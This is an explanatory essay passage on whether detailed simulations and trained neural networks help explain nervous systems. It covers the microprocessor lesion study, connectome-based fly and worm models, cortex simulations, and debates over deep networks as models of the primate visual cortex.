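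Jonas and Kording studied how 64 transistors switched together during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs showed little or no correlation, yet a calculation that assumed the transistors switched independently was badly wrong about how often larger groups switched together. Neuroscientists had found the same weak pairwise and strong group correlations in living neurons and had hoped to learn from them how neurons interact, but the chip produces them with very simple interactions.

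Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns and compared them with 25 signals they knew the chip used. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. But the clock ticks the same way whatever the chip is calculating, so finding it does not reveal how the chip adds. The average activity of whole regions also rose and fell in rhythms that look like brain waves, though in the chip these rhythms are only by-products.

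A method for detecting influence between regions did a little better. It checks whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which collects results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

### What an engineer knows about the chip

An engineering student would explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the parts that the instruction needs. Those parts carry it out, and the cycle repeats with the next instruction. To add two numbers, the chip sends them to an arithmetic unit, which contains an adder for eight-digit binary numbers. That adder is made of one-digit adders, which are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. At every stage the student knows how the output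 depends on the input, and could often design another circuit that does the same job. Jonas and Kording count this as a satisfying understanding of the chip, and it answers all three of Marr's questions.

None of the methods revealed this hierarchy. Starting a game takes many different instructions, so it is hard to link a fault or a burst of activity to any one of them. If the chip had repeated the same addition, researchers might have found the adder by lesioning. A theory would also have helped. Someone who suspected that the chip contained an adder could have searched for one, but methods that only summarise patterns of activity do not show what to search for.

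A chip is very unlike a brain, and Jonas and Kording accept that we should be cautious about generalising from one to the other. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel and come in hundreds of types, and a typical neuron has orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. Brains can also reorganise themselves after damage. But most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor and no randomness, and the experimenters could break any part of it.

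Lesions and tuning curves may be more informative in the brain than in a processor, because areas of the brain seem to be more specialised, while a processor sends almost everything through the same few circuits. Jonas and Kording grant that this is arguable but warn that the specialisation may be partly an illusion, since neurons within a single area often respond in very different ways.

The lesion tests were also crude. They used only three behaviours, all complicated, and recorded only whether a first picture appeared. Good experimenters choose tasks that isolate one ability, as Sternberg did with his lists of digits. Jonas and Kording make this criticism themselves, though they doubt that any task engages only one process in a brain. Their study is strong evidence that more data will not make up for poor tasks and a lack of theory, but much weaker evidence against the same methods used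 by someone with a good hypothesis.

### Bonini's paradox

The simulated chip passes a mechanist's tests. Each of its elements corresponds to a transistor or a wire, and it reproduces what happens inside the real chip. It can run a game that nobody used in building it, and it shows what would happen if any given transistor failed. But someone could have a perfect copy of the program without knowing that the chip adds numbers.

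This is an example of Bonini's paradox, named after Charles Bonini, a business professor who simulated firms in the early 1960s. A model of a complex system becomes harder to understand as it becomes more complete, and a model as complex as its target is just as hard to understand. Jorge Luis Borges wrote a story about a perfectly accurate but useless map, as large as the country it showed. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) quotes a similar point from Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1945 that the best material model of a cat is "another, or preferably the same, cat".

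In *Simulating is not always understanding*, Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) offer a more careful version of the paradox, based on simulations of living cells. They argue that a model becomes hard to analyse mainly when it has more adjustable parameters than the data can determine, and when nobody has worked out how those parameters affect its behaviour. The number of parts matters less. Some simulations contain hundreds of thousands of protein filaments but are fairly easy to analyse, because the filaments follow a few rules whose parameters biologists can measure separately.

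Gelens and colleagues illustrate this with two models of the rhythm of cell division in frog embryos. The detailed one has five changing quantities and 13 free parameters. The simple one has two quantities and three free parameters, because a single measured switch replaces several interacting proteins. Both produce nearly the same rhythm, with a period of about 40 minutes. Many combinations of parameter values in the detailed model give that period, so a good fit is weak evidence that any particular value is right. As with contrast normalisation, leaving things out can be part of the explanation, but the detailed model is still needed to explain how the proteins produce the switch. Gelens and colleagues therefore recommend building a series of models, from detailed to simple, and comparing them to find out which details matter for which behaviour.

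The case for full simulations is that researchers can do experiments on them that they could never do on the original. They can record everything, restore the starting conditions exactly and change one thing at a time, whereas in a living brain they can record only some of the neurons and can't undo a lesion. Jonas and Kording's lesion study took more than 10,000 simulated runs, one for each transistor in each game, without damaging any physical chips.

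In *Modeling complexity*, MacLeod and Nersessian (2018) describe how systems biologists use simulation in this way to cope with problems too complicated to think through unaided. They build a mental picture of the system as they work on the program. This seems a good reply to Bonini's paradox, since a finished simulation may be as baffling as its target but is much easier to investigate. However, experiments on a simulation are informative only if it responds as the original would. We know that the simulated 6502 does, but for nervous systems this is the hardest thing to establish.

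### A worm with 302 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons. In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete diagram of the neurons' connections, or connectome. The worm has less than a tenth as many neurons as the 6502 has transistors, so it might seem the ideal animal to simulate.

Progress has been slow. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that models combining the worm's connectome with a simulated body can now reproduce specific behaviours. These models still fall well short of behaving like a worm in general.

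The main reason is that a connectome contains much less information than a circuit diagram. All the transistors in the 6502 work in the same known way, so the wiring determines almost everything else. The worm's connectome shows which neurons are connected, but not how strongly or quickly one affects another, or even whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. Ten connections of unknown sign allow 1,024 possible circuits, and the worm has thousands of connections.

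Neurons also influence one another without a direct connection, by releasing chemicals that drift through the body. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded. The connectome alone did not predict well how activity spread, partly because of these chemical signals. Recording more activity may not solve the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that different settings of a model can often produce the same recordings, so researchers also need to know what happens when they stimulate or silence particular neurons.

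### A slice of rat cortex and a whole mouse cortex

Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005 to rebuild the brain in a computer from its biological details. He planned to start with a small piece of rat cortex and eventually reach the human brain. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with roughly 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron affects another.

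The team gave each neuron a realistic branching shape and Hodgkin-Huxley-style equations for its ion channels. They had no connectome for this piece of tissue, so they estimated the connections from where branches would pass close to each other and from measurements of samples. They then compared the whole network's activity with experiments they had not used to adjust it, and several results agreed. When they changed the simulated concentration of calcium, the network switched between synchronised and irregular activity.

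Critics disagreed with the project about how much detail a model needs. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* discusses an angry letter that Markram wrote about a rival simulation with much simpler neurons. The article accepts that simple models leave out many complexities of real neurons and fail badly for some of them. But there is plenty of evidence that a model neuron that just adds up weighted inputs from its neighbours approximates many real neurons well.

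*On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) identifies a deeper assumption behind such projects, that scientists already have all the concepts they need and only have to put the pieces together. Markram also helped to launch the Human Brain Project, a much larger European programme. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising it, partly for its narrow approach.

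The 2015 simulation was also limited because the slice received no signals from whiskers or eyes and controlled no movements. It had no task to perform, so the team could check its rhythms and firing rates against real tissue but could not check whether it worked. A vision scientist could have asked the same questions about the slice that Jonas and Kording asked about the chip, but would have had even less evidence to answer them.

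Computers have since become powerful enough for much larger simulations. In November 2025, a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki of Japan's University of Electro-Communications presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex. The simulation has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025). It ran on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. According to a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), each second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute, so simulating an hour of activity would take more than a day.

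The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the model cortex in a resting state, with each neuron divided into many compartments. The institute hopes scientists will use the model to study how seizures spread and how brain waves affect attention. For now, its main achievement is its size and speed. GeekWire reported that Arkhipov himself called it a "technical milestone". Scientists can't use the model to learn how a seizure spreads through a real mouse's brain until its simulated seizures match real ones.

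### Switching on a fly's taste neurons

The best evidence that a simulated brain can predict the results of interventions comes from the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fly's central brain from a connectome with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The model used other researchers' software predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it contacts.

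The model neurons are extremely simple. Let v be the neuron's voltage above its resting level, in millivolts, and let g be the input it is receiving. With time in milliseconds:

dv/dt = (g − v)/20

dg/dt = −g/5

When a neighbour fires, g jumps by 0.275 for every synapse between the two neurons, or drops by 0.275 per synapse if the neighbour is inhibitory. Between these changes, g fades quickly and v more slowly. If v reaches 7, the neuron fires, v returns to zero, and the neuron can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

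For example, a signal through 100 excitatory synapses adds 27.5 to g. The voltage then rises by at most about 4.3 millivolts, peaking some nine milliseconds later, which is too little to make the neuron fire. Two such signals arriving together would raise it by about 8.7 millivolts, so the neuron fires before the voltage gets that high. Shiu and colleagues used the same values for every neuron and took nearly all of them from earlier studies. They adjusted only the 0.275 added per synapse.

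When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube through which it feeds. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. When the researchers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, MN9 fired too. They then randomly shuffled the connection strengths to test whether the wiring mattered. Strong sugar signals activated MN9 in every run with the real wiring, but in only one run out of a hundred with shuffled wiring.

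The researchers next experimented on the model instead of the fly. They activated each of the 200 neurons that responded most to sugar to see which could make MN9 fire. They also silenced each one at eight strengths of sugar signal, for a total of 1,600 combinations. Of the model's 127,400 neurons, they found 47 that responded to sugar and could drive MN9, and 14 of these were also necessary for a normal response. Narrowing the system to so few neurons is the kind of simplification that Bonini's paradox suggests a full simulation can't provide.

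To test such predictions, the researchers used flies whose neurons they could switch on or off with light. In the largest test, they switched on 106 types of neuron from the feeding area, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 of these would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did.

Earlier work had linked a group of taste neurons called Ir94e to an attraction to low levels of salt. Surprisingly, the model also predicted that these neurons would inhibit MN9, though not enough to stop it when the sugar signal was strong. In real flies, switching them on reduced the response to weak sugar water but did not block the response to sugar water twenty times as strong. Switching on bitter-sensing neurons blocked both responses, as the model predicted.

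The other tests concerned grooming. Flies clean their antennae when sensors there detect a disturbance. Two groups of these sensors connect directly to the same neuron in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the neuron, and recordings from flies confirmed this, although someone looking only at the diagram might have expected both groups to activate it. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron, and silencing those three lets the second group activate it. Nobody had tried silencing them in a fly when the paper appeared, so this explanation was still untested.

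Of 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments. Part of that agreement was easy to achieve, because most types of neuron have nothing to do with MN9. In the test of 106 types, always predicting "no movement" would have been right for 92 of them (87 per cent), but would have missed all 14 types that did produce movement. The model found 10 of those 14. Excluding this test, its success rate was 84 per cent, which is still impressive for a model with one adjusted number.

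Some of the model's failures seem to come from what it leaves out. One neuron, Phantom, makes real flies extend the proboscis, apparently by inhibiting a second neuron that normally inhibits a third. In the model, neurons are silent unless something excites them, so the second neuron inhibits nothing and Phantom has no effect. Another neuron, Usnea, probably works by releasing slow chemical signals, which the model omits. Shiu and colleagues conclude that the model will do badly wherever constant inhibition or slow chemical signals are important. A review, *Connectomes*, describes such simulations as twins of the wiring in a single state, not of a living brain that learns and changes with hunger or sleep.

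Researchers may be able to understand the fly's brain piece by piece. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* uses a simplified mathematical analysis of the connectome to predict that the brain's activity largely divides into small, independent circuits, so that stimulating one has little effect on the rest. If experiments on flies confirm this, researchers may not need to understand all 127,400 neurons at once.

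### How a fly sees motion

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues let the properties vary and inferred them from the circuit's function. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 64 types of neuron, 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type are alike, which left 734 unknown numbers, such as how fast each type responds. Without using any recordings of neural activity, they trained the model like an artificial neural network, adjusting these numbers until it could detect movement in film clips.

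They trained 50 models this way, each from a different starting point, and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some fly neurons respond more to increasing light, others to decreasing light. Experimenters had established the preference of 32 types, and the typical prediction of the ten models was right for all of them. The models also correctly predicted that the neurons called T4 and T5 detect movement in particular directions. Models with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers did well on light and dark but badly on direction, so training was necessary to predict direction.

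The researchers could then look inside a model to see how it detected motion. One kind of T4 neuron responds to bright edges that move upwards. Its excitatory inputs come from the centre of the part of the image it responds to, and its inhibitory inputs come from just above the centre and act more slowly. An edge moving upwards reaches the excitatory inputs first, so the neuron responds before the inhibition arrives. If the edge moves downwards, it reaches the inhibitory inputs first, and their delayed effect cancels the excitation. Recordings from real flies support this account.

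But in some of the 50 models, the same T4 neuron preferred downward movement, and in others it had no preferred direction. These models had the same wiring as the rest and were trained on the same task, and they performed it almost as well. The average error was 5.297 for models with the correct preference, 5.316 for those with the opposite one, and 5.357 for those with none. In the models with the opposite preference, two of the neurons that supply inhibition from either side had swapped their preferences for light and dark.

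A model can therefore have the right parts, connections and behaviour but the wrong mechanism. In this case, one measurement is enough to correct the error. If an experimenter records the T4 neuron's preferred direction and discards the models that disagree, the remaining models also get the two inhibiting neurons' preferences right.

A connectome can also yield predictions without a simulation. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) studied the connections of six other types of neuron in the fly's visual system and predicted that they respond to the orientation of lines. This is closer to how an engineer reads a circuit diagram, and it produced a hypothesis because Seung knew what an orientation detector should look like.

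### Simulated brains in simulated bodies

Like Watt's governor, a fly's brain is part of a loop. Its signals move the legs, and the movement changes what the legs sense next. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* presents the first map to join an adult fly's brain to its nerve cord, the equivalent of our spinal cord. The paper found that the neurons that move each part of the body are influenced mainly by sensors in the same part. A simulated brain without legs therefore leaves out much of what controls walking.

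Several groups have therefore linked fly connectomes to physically simulated bodies. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used trial and error to train a network with the fly's wiring to control such a body (*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*). It learned from less experience than networks with other structures.

At a conference in November 2026, Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus presented a more detailed model. According to a Chinese news report by 许 (2026), *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, his team connected each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and also connected thousands of bristles and other sensors to their neurons. When the team prompted the virtual fly to turn left or right, the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord were active in a similar way to those in living flies. Activating those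 neurons while the fly walked forwards also made it turn. These results are better evidence than realistic walking alone because they concern the fly's internal activity and its response to intervention.

Realistic walking is very weak evidence for a brain model. In 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain and released a video of it controlling a virtual body. Two weeks later, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* recounts, a new paper showed how little such a video can prove. In *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026), Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and two colleagues connected the simulated fly body to a model of the worm *C. elegans*. Signals from the fly's body went into the worm's connectome, and a separate artificial network learned to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of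 the fly's six legs. The simulated body walked very much like a fly, even though worms have no legs. They conclude that the exercise "teaches us nothing about either animal".

The trained network between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs could learn whatever was needed to make the body walk. After a male fly's complete connectome was released in September 2026, popular demonstrations showed virtual flies that appeared to play video games. Many of these demonstrations had the same problem. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that the Beat Saber fly had trained on a single song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, the network around the connectome, or the connectome itself, had been trained so heavily that the fly's wiring hardly mattered.

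Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs by reproducing its internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail. They use "simulation" for a model that may match the outputs in some other way. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary would probably make up a memory if asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, while an emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report that it could not. The digital sphinx is a simulation of a walking fly in this sense, even though it contains a connectome.

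Zanichelli and colleagues complain that the field has no agreed tests for telling the two apart, and call for tests that measure responses to controlled changes as well as behaviour. Shiu and colleagues' shuffling experiment is easy to copy. If a virtual fly still walks after someone has scrambled its connectome and retrained the rest of the model, its walking is no evidence that the original wiring was right.

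## Networks trained to recognise objects: predicting neurons and explaining vision

The digital sphinx could walk because artificial neural networks are very flexible. They consist of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes the total through a fixed curve. In 1989 George Cybenko and others proved the universal approximation theorem, which states that networks with a single layer of such units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain to within any chosen margin of error everywhere on that domain.

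For example, the function might be x² for x between 0 and 1. A unit with a very steep curve works almost like a switch, adding a fixed amount to the output once x passes a certain point. Nine such units, each adding 0.1, can form a staircase that starts at 0.05, ends at 0.95 and stays within about 0.05 of x². Ninety-nine units that each add 0.01 can stay within about 0.005. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right weights, or that the network will be right outside the domain.

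If a neuron's firing rate depends continuously on the image an animal sees, some network can reproduce it, whatever mechanism produces the firing. Reproducing the firing rate is therefore weak evidence that a network works like a brain. Networks have shown this flexibility in practice too. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) mention standard networks that learned to sort about a million images of random static into 1,000 randomly assigned categories.

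*Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) defends networks as models of vision but gives an example of a network that predicts without explaining. Researchers trained a seven-layer network to copy a detailed biophysical model of one cortical neuron. The network predicted the cell's responses to new inputs well, but nothing in the cell corresponds to the seven layers.

### A network that reads aloud

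Psychologists had argued about this problem long before anyone compared networks with visual neurons. In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland published a network that learned to pronounce English words. Some units represented spelling, others sound, and 200 more lay between them. The training program went through 2,897 one-syllable words repeatedly, compared the network's output with the correct pronunciation and adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the network pronounced about 97 per cent of the words correctly.

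The network also reproduced a pattern in how quickly people read. People are slower to read "pint" than "hint" because most words that end in "-int" rhyme with "hint". Irregular pronunciation causes much less delay in very common words, such as "have". The network's errors were larger on the words that slow people down, even though nobody had given it pronunciation rules or a dictionary.

In *Networks and Theories* (1991), the psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that such a network is neither a theory nor a simulation of one. Seidenberg and McClelland could say that the weights captured regularities of English spelling, but not which regularities, or how the network used them to pronounce a given word. They also could not tell which of their choices, such as how they coded the letters, had been essential to the human-like results and which had made no difference. McCloskey thought that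 networks could still help psychologists develop theories, much as experiments on animals help researchers understand people.

Seidenberg replied in 1993 by distinguishing descriptive theories from explanatory ones. A descriptive theory summarises the results of one kind of experiment, for example by proposing a set of pronunciation rules because people seem to follow rules. An explanatory theory derives the results from a few general principles that have support elsewhere. His network relied on such principles, including that knowledge is spread over many connections and that learning gradually reduces errors. These principles explain why "pint" is slow to read without anyone interpreting individual weights. Practice with "hint", "mint" and "print" pushes the weights the wrong way for "pint", and only frequent practice with an irregular word can make up for this.

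Later work gave both Seidenberg and McCloskey some support. In 1990 Derek Besner and colleagues found that the network read made-up words such as "mave" much worse than people do. In 1996 David Plaut, McClelland, Seidenberg and Karalyn Patterson published a network with a different code for letters and sounds, which read made-up words about as well as people. Seidenberg's principles held up, but the code turned out to matter a great deal. The modellers learned this by changing the code, as McCloskey's criticism would suggest.

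### How to compare a network with a brain

When a monkey or a person looks at an object, signals pass from the primary visual cortex (V1) through areas including V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where the pattern of firing indicates what the object is. Networks that recognise objects in photographs also process images in stages, or layers. In a convolutional network, each unit responds to a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies the same weights across the whole image. Researchers typically train these networks on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

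To compare a trained network with a brain, researchers:

1. Show the same images to the animal and the network, and record the neurons' firing rates and the units' activity.
2. Choose a layer of the network and use some of the images to find, for each neuron, the weighted sum of that layer's units that best matches its firing rate.
3. Fix those weights and predict the neuron's responses to images left out of step 2.
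4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses, and divide it by the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given the randomness in the recordings.

If z₁, z₂ and so on are the activities of the units, the prediction in step 2 is

predicted rate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

A layer may have tens of thousands of units, while an experiment may use only a few thousand images. With more weights than images, a perfect fit in step 2 could easily be accidental. Researchers therefore usually choose the weights that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which helps keep the weights small. Step 3 tests whether the fitted weights also predict the responses to new images. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the recordings and the noise ceiling is 0.8, the network's score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

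Cao and Yamins argue that the weighted sum doesn't unfairly help the network, because neuroscientists need the same kind of map to predict one monkey's neurons from another's, since no two brains match neuron for neuron. They propose that a network should have to match a monkey's brain as closely as another monkey's brain does, through the same kind of map. This rules out the huge single-layer networks of the approximation theorem, which have nothing that corresponds to the sequence of brain areas. Cao and Yamins admit that weighted sums are somewhat too permissive. For example, they can exaggerate or hide how many neurons prefer faces.

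Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, reported the result that made this method popular. They developed their network to recognise objects, without fitting it to any neurons. According to Cadieu and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, the images used to develop the network showed entirely different kinds of object from the test images. The network's top layer predicted about half of the variation in the responses of IT neurons, far more than earlier models did. A middle layer best predicted V4 responses.

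The network predicted the neurons' responses better than a model given only each object's category, position and size, so the responses depended on more than these facts. The approximation theorem does not explain this result, because it shows only that some network can imitate IT. It gives no reason to expect a network trained to label photographs to resemble IT internally.

### Whether better networks still predict neurons better

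Engineers no longer seem to improve models of the brain simply by making networks better at recognising objects. Earlier networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict neurons better, which suggested that this approach would work. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compared more than 600 networks and found that as networks grew, their recognition behaviour kept becoming more like that of people and monkeys, but their predictions of neural activity stopped improving.

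Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, extended the comparison to eight sets of recordings, from electrodes in monkeys to brain scans of people. They described the relation between the score S and the amount of training X with the curve

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

where E, A, λ and α are numbers fitted to the results. As X grows, S approaches E, which can be well below a perfect score. Suppose that E is 0.6, α is 0.3 and a network with plenty of training scores 0.5. Ten times as much training halves the gap to 0.6, which gives 0.55, and another tenfold increase gives 0.575. The scores levelled off like this on all eight data sets.

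The network's design mattered mainly when training was limited. CORnet-S, which imitates some features of the visual system, did well with little training, but with more training, much less brain-like designs matched it and could outperform it. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) had already found that very different designs predicted human brain activity equally well after training and fitting. A high score is therefore not enough to identify which design is closest to the brain's.

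Gokce and colleagues found two ways to keep improving the scores. Training the network partly on brain recordings produced moderate gains on most of the data sets. Using more recordings to fit the map in step 2 had the largest effect of all, and each doubling of the recordings added roughly the same amount to the score. The extra recordings improve prediction, but they complicate the claim that the score measures how brain-like a network is, because they raise the score without changing the network.

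### Images made to drive a neuron

A network that predicts a neuron's response to any image can also be used to design images that excite that neuron. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo did this with neurons in area V4 of monkeys. After fitting a network to the neurons, they repeatedly altered the pixels of an image in whatever way most increased the predicted response of one chosen neuron. The results were swirling patterns that didn't look like natural objects. When the monkeys saw them, the chosen neurons typically responded about 40 per cent more strongly than they had to natural images. The researchers also tried to excite one neuron while keeping its neighbours quiet, which was harder but worked at least partly for most of the neurons they tested.

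Edgar Walker, Andreas Tolias and colleagues ran a similar test in mice the same year. They trained a network directly on recordings from the visual cortex and used it to design an image for each neuron. These images excited the neurons more than the simple striped patches that textbooks describe as ideal for V1.

In 2025, Tolias's group published a much larger model of the mouse visual cortex in *Nature*. They trained it on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching films. After a little extra training, it could predict neural responses in new mice, and it could also predict responses to moving dots and other patterns very unlike the films. The researchers also used the model's description of a neuron's responses to predict the neuron's anatomical type, which they checked against electron microscope images. But this network learned from recordings of neurons, not from labelled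 photographs, so its success does not show that the brain's responses result from learning to recognise objects.

These experiments are much stronger evidence than a good score on another batch of photographs, because the designed images were unlike those used to fit the models and an image is a cause of a neuron's firing. However, the experiments change only what the animal sees. In the simulations based on a fly's wiring, a researcher can silence one model neuron and then silence the same neuron in a fly. This isn't possible with a network fitted with weighted sums, because none of its units corresponds to a particular neuron.

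Designed images can also expose differences between networks and people. In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues searched for images that produced nearly the same activity in a late layer of a network as an ordinary photograph did. The network classified these images as the same object as the photograph, but people usually couldn't recognise anything in them.

### The cat with an elephant's skin

Bowers and colleagues object to ranking networks by how well they predict large datasets. Brain-Score, a public ranking of this kind, gives a network an overall score for each experiment, averaged over images that differ in shape, colour, texture, position and much else. The score doesn't show which of these features the network used. Psychologists would normally find out by changing one feature at a time.

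Robert Geirhos and colleagues did so in 2019. They used a program that repaints one picture with the texture of another to make test images, including one of a cat with an elephant's skin. People call this a cat. A standard network classified it as an elephant with 64 per cent confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. When people identified such pictures by either shape or texture, they chose shape about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for ResNet-50, a widely used network.

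This could also explain some of the networks' success at predicting neurons. In ordinary photographs, things with an elephant's skin nearly always have an elephant's shape. Units that respond to the skin could therefore predict neurons that respond to the shape, and testing on more ordinary photographs would not reveal the difference.

Engineers have since reduced networks' preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on photographs with randomly exchanged textures, after which it chose shape 81 per cent of the time. In 2023 a much larger network from Google reached 87 per cent. Bowers and colleagues respond that networks trained to prefer shape still relied on other clues, such as the colour of one segment, when they learned to classify new objects. When networks use shape, they seem to depend on small stretches of outline. Rearranging the parts of a camel's silhouette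 disrupted one network less than making its outline jagged, but it disrupted people more.

Another experiment concerns how an object's parts are arranged. In 1996 John Hummel and Brian Stankiewicz taught people to identify simple figures made of connected lines, and then showed them two kinds of altered figure:

- In one, a single line had moved so that it was now below the line it joined instead of above it, or the other way round.
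- In the other, two lines had moved, which changed more of the picture but kept every such relation the same.

People often mistook the second kind for the original but rarely made this mistake with the first. In 2021, Gaurav Malhotra, Bowers and colleagues gave networks the same test, and the networks mistook both kinds for the original. Extra training on such relations didn't fix this. The result shows that the networks tested lacked something that people use to recognise objects. It doesn't prove that no network could pass, because these networks were much smaller than the best current ones.

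### Similar output and similar process

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin illustrated the underlying logical point in 2023 with a digital clock that perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one, even though it has no gears or spring. If a network works like the brain, it should predict the brain's activity, but concluding from good predictions that the network works like the brain is a logical mistake called affirming the consequent.

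Most scientific evidence has this form, however, and it can still be strong. Its strength depends on how often a wrong model would make the same prediction. Suppose a network that works like the visual system would score highly nine times in ten. If networks that work differently would score highly six times in ten, a high score multiplies the odds that a network works like the visual system by only 1.5. If they would do so one time in twenty, it multiplies those odds by 18.

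Cao and Yamins believe it is hard for a network to predict neurons well by accident. In their companion paper, they compare the networks' success with the discovery of the structure of DNA, where a wrong model would have been very unlikely to produce the right X-ray pattern. They point out that untrained networks, shallower networks and layers matched with the wrong brain area predicted neurons less well than the right layer of a trained network.

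Bowers and colleagues cite evidence that a network can score highly by relying on the wrong features. Marin Dujmović and colleagues added small patches of pixels to photographs so that a network could classify them by the patches alone. They then compared the network with IT neurons by a different method, which checks whether pairs of images that produce similar activity in the network also do so in the brain. When the patches were in suitable places, the network matched IT about as well as one that had learned from ordinary photographs. The researchers had chosen those places to imitate the pattern in IT, so the study doesn't show that ordinary high scores are usually misleading.

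Untrained networks also often predict brain activity fairly well, and a network's score tends to rise with the number of independent dimensions in its activity. A varied enough set of units may be able to predict almost anything. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, reply that this would not explain why early layers best match early brain areas and late layers best match late ones. Their reply would be good if this ordering were reliable, but Bowers and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of human brain scans, by Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam, in which the ordering did not appear.

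### Explaining a network by what shaped it

Cao and Yamins accept that nobody can understand a large network by reading its weights. Like Seidenberg, they look for the explanation in how the network came to have those weights. A modeller chooses an objective (the task to be learned), an architecture (the general layout of the units) and a learning rule. In an animal, these correspond to what it needs vision for, its anatomy, and the processes of evolution and learning. If the modeller's three choices are enough to produce units that behave like V4 neurons, they help explain why the neurons behave that way.

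An older example is a network that Bruno Olshausen and David Field described in 1996. They trained it to represent natural images accurately while keeping its total activity low, and its units came to respond most strongly to edges at particular angles, much like neurons in V1. This explains the neurons' responses in the same way that efficient coding explains contrast normalisation, but recognising objects is a much harder task than representing images with little activity.

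Cao and Yamins argue that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, and the more alike two successful systems are likely to be. They call this the contravariance principle. A network could tell a circle from a square on a plain background by counting corners, measuring area or checking one well-placed pixel, but hardly any such trick will work for 1,000 kinds of object in natural scenes. Cao and Yamins therefore advise researchers to start with hard, realistic tasks, whereas experimental psychologists usually simplify a task until only one thing varies.

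Yamins and Nayebi have formalised part of this principle as theorems. Suppose one network has two units with inputs p and q, and another has two units with inputs p + q and p − q. Each input in one network is a weighted sum of the inputs in the other, so the standard comparison treats the networks as equivalent. Each unit then replaces negative values with zero, as units in many networks do. If p is 1 and q is −1, the first network's units give 1 and 0, while the second's give 0 and 2. Over a range of inputs, no weighted sum of the first network's outputs can reproduce the second's. So if two networks match under the standard comparison both before and after this step, and the task makes real use of the step, their individual units must match too.

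According to a further theorem, two networks that match at their last layer must also match at their earlier layers, apart from rare exceptions. This would be a strong reason to expect artificial networks and brains to converge, but the theorem applies only to minimal networks, which have no redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi say that researchers still have to find out whether real brains and networks are close enough to minimal. One reason to doubt it is that a network that can memorise a million random labels has a great deal of spare capacity.

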